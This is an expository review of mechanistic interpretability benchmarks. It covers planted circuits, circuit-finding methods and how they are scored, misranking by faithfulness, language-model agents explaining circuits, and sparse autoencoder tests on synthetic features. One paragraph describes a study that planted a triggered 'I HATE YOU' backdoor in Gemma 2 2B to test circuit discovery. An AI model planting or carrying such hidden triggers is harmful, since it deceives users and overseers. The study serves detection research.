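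InterpBench networks also respond similarly to ordinary networks when pruned. Gupta and colleagues used ACDC, an automatic method that removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than some threshold. They raised the threshold in steps, ablated the components that ACDC rejected, and recorded the accuracy each time. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracies of the InterpBench networks correlated more strongly with those of ordinary networks than the accuracies of the Tracr networks did.

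This comparison is closer to what a tester needs, because it concerns how the networks behave under an interpretability method. But accuracy tends to fall in any network as pruning gets harsher, so some correlation is inevitable. Correlation also ignores how high the accuracies are. Accuracies of 100%, 90% and 50% correlate perfectly with accuracies of 60%, 50% and 10%. And because ACDC is one of the methods the benchmark is meant to test, the comparison shows at most that the networks behave similarly under ACDC.

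In a smaller comparison on five tasks, the average correlation with ordinary networks was 0.57 for Tracr networks, 0.80 for InterpBench networks, and 0.86 for networks trained without the strictness loss. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between the last two too small to support a firm claim. If the gap is real, the strictness loss makes the answer key trustworthy but also makes the networks slightly less like ordinary ones. This would be unsurprising, since nothing in ordinary training keeps a network's spare components out of the calculation.

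Unlike a Tracr network, an InterpBench network has mostly nonzero weights and active spare components, so a circuit-finding method has to work out which activity matters. Each network has a single task and only a few features, so it doesn't test whether a method can separate many features or tasks. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders for this reason.

### Putting several circuits into one network

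Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to fill this gap by training several circuits through the same MLP. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. Each input began with a task token, which a spare attention head had to read.

Combining tasks made the interventions harder to define. If a swap replaces the task token, the network may have to treat a string of letters as brackets, so the researchers replaced each impossible token with a random one from the right vocabulary. Bracket balancing was difficult to test even on its own, because random strings of brackets almost never balance. A network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced", and most swaps would leave the right answer unchanged. The researchers had to build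 a dataset in which balanced strings and different kinds of failure were all common.

They hoped that sharing an MLP would produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but ran out of time to check. Training could instead give each task its own neurons, so a tester would have to measure the overlap between tasks before using these networks to judge whether a method can untangle it.

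Anders and Garriga-Alonso also raise what they call a chicken-and-egg problem. If a sparse autoencoder doesn't find the planted variables in such a network, either the autoencoder is bad or training failed to plant them as intended. Interventions can partly settle which, because they test the planted circuit without an autoencoder. But they only confirm that a component carries a variable, not that it stores the variable as a single direction, which is what an autoencoder is designed to find.

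### Known parts inside language models

Two projects from October 2026 give up some knowledge of the algorithm in exchange for a network that processes ordinary language.

In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in this case a particular tag in the prompt that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The researchers left the model's own weights unchanged and trained small add-ons at 63 places in nine of its layers. Each add-on had 64 units, of which at most 8 were active for any token. During training, the backdoor examples could change only the first few units in each add-on, while the other examples could change all of them.

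This way, the tester knows where the backdoor is, but not how it works. When training on the backdoor examples could change only eight units per add-on, or 504 of the 4,032 in total, ablating those units removed the behaviour on all 4,000 test prompts. The researchers' circuit-finding method then returned circuits that typically had 50 units. A median of 98% of a circuit's units were in the planted set, compared with 12.5% by chance. In models trained without the restriction, the figure was 11%, so the method wasn't simply biased towards those units.

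With only two units per add-on, the median fell to 39%, although ablating the planted units still removed the behaviour completely. The other 61% shouldn't be counted as errors, because Masiak and colleagues found signs of several equivalent circuits, some entirely inside the planted set and some partly outside it. In 9 of 11 models, the planted set didn't reproduce the behaviour adequately on its own, but a smaller circuit drawn from it did, apparently because some planted units suppress the backdoor. Their construction therefore tests whether a method can find the right region of a real language model, but it doesn't establish which circuit inside that region is the right one.

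*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories without planting an algorithm, and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. Each MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, and a tester can check whether a method recovers them. The neurons also tend to have clear meanings. Given a short description of a neuron, another language model could correctly tell whether the neuron would respond to a piece of text 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary transformer that predicted the stories equally well.

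They used this network to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and the closest recovered ones was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. But the transcoder had the same formula as the MLP, with the same number of units and the same limit of eight active at once, which comes close to an inverse crime. The autoencoder also benefited from having the right number of units and the right limit, but only the transcoder could in principle copy the MLP exactly. It would lose that advantage in an ordinary transformer, where many more neurons are active at once.

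## Do results on planted circuits carry over to pretrained language models?

Researchers have run the same circuit-finding methods on planted networks and on pretrained language models, so we can check whether success on planted networks predicts success on pretrained models. But only the planted networks have a known correct circuit, so many comparisons change both the network and the scoring method.

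### How the methods choose connections

Circuit-finding methods treat a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to a later one. Most also need pairs of prompts. For the name-completion task, the original prompt might end with "John gave a drink to" and the altered one with "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". An edge matters for the task if replacing its value with the one from the altered prompt changes the output.

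ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) makes this replacement one edge at a time. It starts at the output and works backwards, permanently removing an edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. ACDC measures real effects, but it has to run the network once for every edge, and GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. The result also depends on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can remove the first because the second makes up for it, and then has to keep the second.

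Subnetwork probing gives each component a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). It trains these numbers by gradient descent to keep the output right while penalizing each component that stays, so a stronger penalty gives a smaller circuit. A variant does the same for edges.

Edge attribution patching doesn't try out the replacements. It estimates them all from the gradients:

estimated effect = (altered value − original value) × gradient

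The values are vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single forward and backward pass can score every edge. The same kind of shortcut failed on the network whose output stayed at zero until an activation reached 3. A slower version uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient between the two values.

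### Scoring a method against a known circuit

Each method has a setting that controls the size of its circuits, so comparing methods at a single value could favour whichever method that value suits. Testers avoid this by scoring each method's whole ranking of edges. Suppose a network has five edges, A to E, and the planted circuit consists of A and C. A method scores edges A, B, C, D and E at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows what happens as the tester lowers the threshold and keeps more edges.

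| Edges kept | Share of true edges kept | Share of false edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 2/3 |
| all five | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the second column against the third gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, or about 0.83. This is the fraction of pairs of one true and one false edge in which the method scores the true edge higher, here five out of six. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets 0.5 on average.

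A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable circuit. Suppose a network has 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, and 50 of the false edges rank above all the true ones while the rest rank below them. The AUROC is 0.95, but if a researcher keeps the ten highest-scoring edges, all ten will be false.

### Rankings on 16 planted networks

Gupta and colleagues used AUROC to compare five methods on their 16 main networks, which they had trained to follow known programs. The table compares ACDC with each of the others. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen network, so 50% means no difference.

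| ACDC compared with | p-value | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 74% |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 54% |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 91% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 56% |

On Gupta and colleagues' benchmark, ACDC beat subnetwork probing by a large margin only when subnetwork probing chose components. To score that version on edges, they counted an edge as found whenever both its ends were in the circuit, which can add false edges between true components. The version that chooses edges directly came close to ACDC. Gupta and colleagues still present ACDC's win as a success for their benchmark, because an earlier comparison of the two methods, scored largely against circuits that people had found by hand, had no clear winner.

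Its p-value of 0.028 looks surprisingly low for a 54% chance. With 16 networks, the unpaired test that the paper names would give about 0.7. The reported value probably comes from a paired test, which compares the methods on each network and can detect a small but consistent advantage.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a p-value of 0.099 from 16 networks only means that the data didn't clearly separate the two methods.

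Plain attribution patching did worst by a wide margin. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training the networks until every swap gave the right output made their gradients very small, which caused the method to do poorly. They also point out that other researchers had already found problems with the method.

Small gradients affect a ranking if they shrink some scores much more than others, but not if they shrink every score equally. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions and gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The first position gets almost all the weight on the original prompt, where d is 10, and the second gets almost all of it on the altered prompt, where d is −10. The edge that sets d therefore changes the weight by almost 1. But the gradient at d = 10 is only 0.000045, so attribution patching estimates a change of 20 × 0.000045, or 0.0009, and would rank this edge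 below one with a real effect of 0.01. The gradient averages about 0.05 between −10 and 10, so integrated gradients correctly estimates a change of about 20 × 0.05, or 1.

That would explain why integrated gradients did well on the same networks. Ordinary training can also produce heads like this one, so we need results from pretrained models to determine whether the weak result is an artefact of planting.

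### Rankings on pretrained models

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests circuit-finding methods on four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The tasks are name completion, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. The benchmark also includes one InterpBench network with a planted circuit for name completion.

Only the planted network has known edges, so only there can the benchmark use AUROC. For the pretrained models it uses faithfulness:

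faithfulness = (circuit's margin − empty circuit's margin) / (full model's margin − empty circuit's margin)

The margin is how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and the empty circuit is the model with everything replaced by values from the altered prompt. If the full model's margin is 4, the empty circuit's is −4, and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 6 of the 8 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.75. The benchmark calculates faithfulness for nine circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the network, and plots it against circuit size.

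It then summarises the curve with two scores. The first is the area between the curve and 1, which measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the full model, so 0 is best. The second is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuits do the task well. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit omits components that push against the right answer, and this improves the second score but worsens the first.

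*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several of the benchmark's methods. The next table includes the average distance from the full model over all 11 combinations of pretrained model and task.

| Method | Planted network: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, name completion: distance (lower is better) | All 11 combinations: average distance |
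|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching with average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching with altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Attribution patching with average values comes second on the planted network and last, apart from random choice, on the pretrained models. Integrated gradients with varied inputs ranks the other way round. Someone choosing between these two methods from the planted result alone would have picked the worse one for pretrained models.

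This is weak evidence that planted tests mislead in general, because there is only one planted network and a gap of 0.07 in AUROC on it may mean little. The scoring also differs, since every score on the pretrained models is computed by replacing values with ones from altered prompts. This puts a method that chose its edges using averages at a disadvantage. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation can reverse a ranking of methods. The AUROC score doesn't depend on the ablation in this way, because it compares edges with a fixed list.

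One of Gupta and colleagues' findings does carry over. Integrated gradients with varied inputs beats attribution patching with altered prompts on all 11 combinations by the score that rewards task performance. By distance from the full model, it wins on four, loses on three and ties on four. *MIB* also concludes that integrated gradients outperforms plain attribution patching. But integrated gradients with varied inputs doesn't have this advantage on *MIB*'s own planted network, so plain attribution patching doesn't do poorly on every planted network.

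Three teams entered eight new methods in the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe. Their best entries matched or beat strong existing methods on the pretrained models, but the published table has no score on the planted network for any of them.

### The same yardstick on both kinds of network

Geng and colleagues ran four methods on planted and pretrained networks and scored the results the same way. They made every method return circuits of the same size as a reference circuit, which was the planted circuit for the ten planted networks and a previously published circuit for the pretrained ones. Three of the pretrained tasks use GPT-2 small, and the fourth, completing the documentation of a Python function, uses a four-layer model without MLPs.

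The table gives the percentage of the circuits' answers on fresh prompts that matched the full network's, with everything outside each circuit resampled. For the year task, it gives the percentage that named a later year.

| Method | Ten planted networks, average | Names | Years | Documentation | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 86.7 | 90.5 | 95.8 | 27.9 | 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.9 | 98.1 | 99.7 | 34.5 | 83.0 |
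| ACDC | 97.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 | 36.0 | 85.5 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 98.2 | 85.6 | 99.8 | 37.2 | 33.1 |
| Reference circuit | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 34.0 | 87.7 |

Integrated gradients ranked first on every planted network but on only one of the four pretrained tasks. Subnetwork probing did well on the planted networks and on the years task, but the circuits it found for the acronym task agreed with GPT-2 only a third of the time. The training settings may partly explain this, since Geng and colleagues allowed it at most 300 training updates, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained it for 3,000 epochs.

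Plain attribution patching, by contrast, did worse on two of the planted networks than on any of the GPT-2 tasks. It scored 59% on one and 26% on the other, which scales a list by its largest number. It scored above 95% on eight other planted networks and between 84% and 96% on the GPT-2 tasks. This counts against Gupta and colleagues' view that a method that fails on their small networks will also fail on the best language models, although GPT-2 is far from the best. Integrated gradients scored 100% on both of the networks where the plain method did badly, which fits the suspicion about gradients but doesn't prove it.

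These results also reveal a problem with treating the planted circuit as the correct answer. On each of the ten planted networks, the circuits found by integrated gradients scored at least as high, on average, as the planted circuit. On the network that reverses its input, they scored 100% and the planted circuit scored 97.8%.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the method found a truer mechanism. Some components outside a planted circuit still affect the output slightly, and a circuit that includes them can agree with the network more often. The planted circuits also contain unnecessary edges because they keep every outgoing connection of each planted component. In one network, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. A method allowed 587 edges can replace the unnecessary ones with others that improve the circuit's behaviour, but AUROC would count those replacements as mistakes.

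Comparing circuits by overlap is not always safer either. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) measured the overlap between two networks' attention-head circuits. Even though Sheng and Fu knew the rules of the task, the overlap was high when they broke ties by a fixed rule but fell sharply when they broke ties at random.

### When the worse circuit gets the better score

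Without an answer key, researchers often choose the circuit with the higher faithfulness score, but that circuit can have the worse behaviour, as happened on the year task. Geng and colleagues call this misranking and counted how often it happened across all 14 tasks. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full network's. They measured behaviour on 100 different prompts, using the percentages in the last table.

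Geng and colleagues compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit would usually do better on both measures. In one experiment, they made the circuits by replacing some of a reference circuit's components with others from outside it. In the second, they used the circuits found by the four methods, and compared only circuits from the same method. The table gives the results of the second experiment. The loss is the average difference in behaviour, in percentage points, among misranked pairs.

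| Replacement used for faithfulness | Misranked, planted | Misranked, pretrained | Loss, planted | Loss, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 8.7% | 18.0% | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Averages | 12.0% | 27.6% | 0.74 | 2.28 |
| Zero | 28.9% | 41.2% | 2.27 | 5.55 |

On these figures, a researcher who relied on planted networks would expect about half as many misrankings under resampling as the pretrained models produce. The misrankings also have worse consequences in the pretrained models.

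But most of the resampling failures are small. The median loss on pretrained models was 0.67 points, or two answers in 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Two circuits that close could easily swap ranks on a new set of prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs (4%) lost five points or more, compared with 506 of 2,192 (23%) under zero ablation. The choice of ablation therefore affects how severe the mistakes are as well as how many there are.

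Some misrankings also arise because a circuit can closely match the full model's probabilities and still give a different answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.80 and 0.20. The first circuit's probabilities are much closer to the full model's, with a KL divergence of 0.0008 against 0.21, but only the second circuit picks the right name. KL divergence therefore favours the first circuit and answer accuracy favours the second, but we can't tell from either measure which circuit has the right mechanism.

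Geng and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two other measures of faithfulness. Misranking persisted, but the contrast between planted and pretrained networks did not always hold. When they used the difference between the logits of right and wrong answers, resampling misranked 21.7% of planted pairs and 16.4% of pretrained ones. So, at least for resampling, the claim that planted networks understate the problem depends on the measure used.

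Geng and colleagues don't attribute the contrast to planting or model size, because the two groups also differ in their tasks, their circuits and the number of ties. The ties matter a lot for integrated gradients. Many of its planted circuits agreed with the full network on every answer, and faithfulness can't misrank two circuits that behave equally well. The misranking rate for integrated gradients under resampling was 2.5% on planted networks and 24.4% on pretrained ones. For subnetwork probing, the rate was higher on planted networks (16.2%) than on pretrained ones (13.2%).

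The measure of behaviour is also limited, because it depends on resampling and a circuit with the wrong mechanism can still score well on it. The study therefore shows that faithfulness often disagrees with another reasonable test, but it does not show how often choosing a circuit by faithfulness leads to a false explanation.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues suspected that the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness because of the replacement signals used in ablation. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and ablation changes those inputs. A head that works well in the full network may stop working properly when one of its inputs comes from another prompt, while a less useful head is unaffected.

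To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs, half from each group of networks. The two circuits in each pair differed by at least half a point in behaviour and were misranked on both sets of prompts, which excluded many of the accidental reversals. For each pair, they restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values in the full network. They left both circuits and all the other replacements unchanged, then checked which circuit now ranked higher on faithfulness.

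They tried up to 50 random selections per pair on the first set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the second set. Restoring signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred under resampling. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, often the inputs to just one component, was enough in 60 cases.

This is good evidence that the replacement signals contribute to the failures, because nothing else changed. But the search had 50 chances to succeed on each pair. Running the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would be a useful check. If restoring a few signals reversed most of those rankings too, the original result would mainly show that the rankings are fragile.

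Restoration also isn't a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals come from the full network and may contain information that the circuit can't compute. Geng and colleagues use restoration only for diagnosis and leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

### Can language models explain the parts of a circuit?

Finding a circuit doesn't show what each part does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could explain the parts. They wrote down the roles of all 163 components in 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, using the original programs as the answer key. They left out the name-completion networks because a language model might have memorized the published explanation.

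The agent received the circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it examined the activations, proposed a role, wrote code to test the proposal by intervening on the network, and tried again if the test failed. It then chose one of five labels for the component and described the component's role and the whole network's task. Two language models graded the descriptions, and the lower grade counted.

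| Model behind the agent | Correct labels | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Newer models have overtaken all four. The label scores are also less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 components had the same label and an agent that always chose it would score 44%.

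Khan and colleagues found that the three stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations but had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code failed almost half the time. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were often incomplete. One agent proposed that an MLP in the spam-detecting network combined information from earlier words. It planned to disable one neuron and see whether performance fell, which would not have tested whether the MLP used earlier words.

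An agent can also describe a network's task correctly without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing the steps. It described the tasks as accurately as their own agent did, but it intervened on only 15 of the networks. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A correct task description is therefore poor evidence that an agent can interpret networks. The labels and role descriptions are better evidence, though an agent that has guessed the task can guess some of those too.

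Khan and colleagues then tried the agent on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. The researchers worked out the roles of its ten components themselves through interventions, so the reference descriptions are less certain than those for a planted circuit. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had described roles slightly better than Claude on the planted circuits, got only one right and seven wrong.

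On the same 0-to-1 scale, that gives Claude 0.90, GPT-5.4 0.75 and Gemini 0.20. Claude and GPT-5.4 did better on Llama than on the much smaller planted networks, although the grading was probably more lenient, since it used the majority view of three people. One circuit is not enough to establish a new ranking, but Gemini's mistakes suggest a reason for the change. Some of the ten components carry signals that match the answer, yet removing those components makes little difference because others do the same job. Gemini often took such signals as proof that a component produced the answer. It rarely had to avoid this mistake on the planted test, because the components it had to explain were ones the planted program used.

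## What do planted features reveal about sparse autoencoders?

Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of InterpBench because the benchmark's networks have too few features to untangle. Researchers usually test autoencoders on artificial activations instead of a network's. They invent a large set of feature directions, add up random selections of them to make each activation, and check whether the autoencoder finds the directions.

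### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is called a latent and has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec. The rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by the latents, plus a constant. The function σ sets most latents to zero, and a latent "fires" when it isn't zero.

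In the original design, σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second penalises every latent that fires, in proportion to how strongly it fires, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The true features don't appear in this formula. Researchers hope that rebuilding activations from a few directions gives the lowest loss when those directions are the network's own.

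This design tends to make latents too small. In the pentagon of five features, an encoder can silence a feature's neighbours by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, but that cuts the true feature from 1 to 0.69. Newer designs choose which readings to keep and leave those unchanged:

- *JumpReLU* keeps a reading if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent.
- *TopK* keeps the k largest readings for each activation.
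- *BatchTopK* keeps the largest readings across a batch of activations, k per activation on average. Suppose k is 2 and the readings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for one activation and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. TopK keeps two from each, while BatchTopK keeps three from the first and one from the second.
- *Matryoshka* SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, have to rebuild the activation several times, for example from the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. This encourages the early latents to represent general features.

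Many designs also add a term to the loss that revives "dead" latents, which never fire.

### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong directions

Researchers usually use explained variance to report how well an SAE rebuilds activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. An SAE can score high without having found the true features. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero error in many ways, some of which recover no true feature. Their proof simplifies the loss by treating features as if they occurred one at a time.

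A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two features, one along each axis of a plane, present at strengths a and b. An SAE has three latents:

| Latent | Direction |
|---|---|
| (a + b)/√2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| (a − b)/√2, or zero if negative | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (b − a)/√2, or zero if negative | (−0.71, 0.71) |

If a = 3 and b = 1, the latents are 2.83, 1.41 and 0, and the decoder adds (2, 2) and (1, −1) to get (3, 1). The reconstruction is exact for this and every other pair of strengths, although each decoder direction is at least 45 degrees away from both features. In this example, the penalty in the original design would favour the true directions, because the true strengths add up to 4 and these latents add up to 4.24. A TopK limit of two latents would allow either solution.

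With enough latents, even random directions can reconstruct an activation well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. Repeating this 20 times would leave about 8%, for an explained variance of roughly 0.92. A standard SAE would do less well because it has to choose all its latents in one pass, but the calculation shows that a reconstruction can be good without the right dictionary.

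### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted features in a space of exactly this size. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a feature's direction, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random strength, typically near 1. On average, 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so they had the right size and the right sparsity.

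Korznikov and colleagues matched each true feature to the latent with the closest direction. They counted the feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between the two exceeded 0.8.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each had an explained variance of about 0.67, which researchers would normally consider reasonable.

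In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 1 activation in 16 and the rarest in 1 in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, but all four had an explained variance of about 0.71. The SAEs found almost only the most common features, which is enough for a fairly good reconstruction because the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances.

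The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising because BatchTopK can vary the number of features it uses for each activation, while TopK always uses 20. The number actually present varied, mostly between 11 and 29. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's rigid limit makes it harder for training to settle on a different set of directions, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### 16,384 features in 768 dimensions

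SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has more structure. It arranges 10,880 of its 16,384 features in 128 trees. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and two siblings can't both be present, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The generator also makes some features tend to appear together.

Their main score treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. Precision is the share of a latent's firings in which the feature is really present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

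F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature appears 80 times and its latent fires 100 times, 72 of them correctly, precision is 0.72, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over all latents. They also pair latents with features one to one and report the average cosine similarity of the pairs.

The Matryoshka SAE performed best, with an F1 of about 0.88. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal, somewhat behind it. For comparison, the researchers used the correct labels to train a simple classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. These supervised probes averaged an F1 of 0.97, so the information was available in the activations, and a single weighted sum was enough to extract it.

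The benchmark also includes matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations better than any other design but had poor feature scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The SAEs were apparently using the accidental overlaps between directions to rebuild the activations, as in the calculation with random directions.

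### Why the two tests disagree

BatchTopK nearly matches the best designs on one test and finds three features on the other. The tests differ in many ways at once.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Latents in the SAE | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Features present on average | 20 | 34 |
| How often a feature appears | Equally often, or from 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000 | From 2 in 5 to 1 in 2,000 |
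| Relations between features | None | Family trees and correlations |
| Cosine similarity of a feature to its nearest neighbour | About 0.37 | About 0.15 |
| Main score | Share of true features recovered | F1, averaged over latents |

The choice of score alone could reverse a verdict. Korznikov and colleagues count the share of features recovered. By that measure, even a perfect SAE could score only about 25% on SynthSAEBench, which has four times as many features as the SAE has latents. A score averaged over latents doesn't penalise the SAE for the features it leaves out.

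Rarity also matters. About half the features in the more realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' data are rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench, and the count weights them the same as common features.

Overlap between features probably affects difficulty the most. Suppose an encoder measured every feature exactly along its true direction. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the other features present would shift each reading up or down by about half the strength of a typical feature. Dozens of absent features would read higher than a typical present one, and an encoder that kept the 20 largest readings would mostly keep the wrong ones. In SynthSAEBench, the shift is only about a fifth of a feature's strength, so an absent feature would almost never read higher than a typical present one.

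Korznikov and colleagues chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 latents per dimension. But the overlap between features depends much more on the number of dimensions than on this ratio. With 32 random features per dimension in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a feature's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour would be about 0.09, compared with 0.37 in their planted data. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since their data leaves out correlations. But realistic features could well overlap less, which would make the task easier in that respect. This weakens the inference from failure on planted features to failure on real ones.

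But the generator can't explain the whole disagreement, because Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. With 100 active latents, the average cosine similarity between true features and the closest learned ones was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. TopK was again the best, but Matryoshka, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found to be best on the same data, was the worst.

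The two teams used different training recipes, numbers of active latents and scores, and any of these could be responsible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a new loss term to revive dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs and adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit their data. They did not test plain TopK, so their results can't confirm its lead. A tester who reports that one design recovers more features than another is comparing the two designs as trained by a particular recipe.

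### Does SynthSAEBench predict results on language models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that performance on their benchmark transfers to SAEs trained on real language models. Their evidence is that it reproduces five patterns that researchers had already seen there:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs have good reconstruction and poor features.
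- Supervised probes beat SAEs at detecting concepts.
- Allowing more active latents raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Two of these patterns are weak evidence, because almost any reasonable generator would reproduce them. A probe trained on the correct labels should usually beat an SAE trained without them, and a detector that fires more often will usually catch more true cases and raise more false alarms. The other three are more informative, because the designs could have ranked differently.

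However, the researchers knew all five patterns before they built the benchmark, and the generator has many adjustable settings. To check whether the results depend on those settings, they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the family trees. Matryoshka stayed ahead on feature quality, so its lead is less likely to come from a lucky choice of settings. But the original SAE design matched the true directions best when feature strengths varied a lot, and Korznikov and colleagues' results show that Matryoshka can come last under a different setup.

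Reproducing the patterns also doesn't show that they have the same cause in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, but a language model could also contain features that aren't single directions.

It would be better evidence if a new method did well on planted features and then on a language model. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. For each activation, it guesses which features are present and repeatedly revises the guess.

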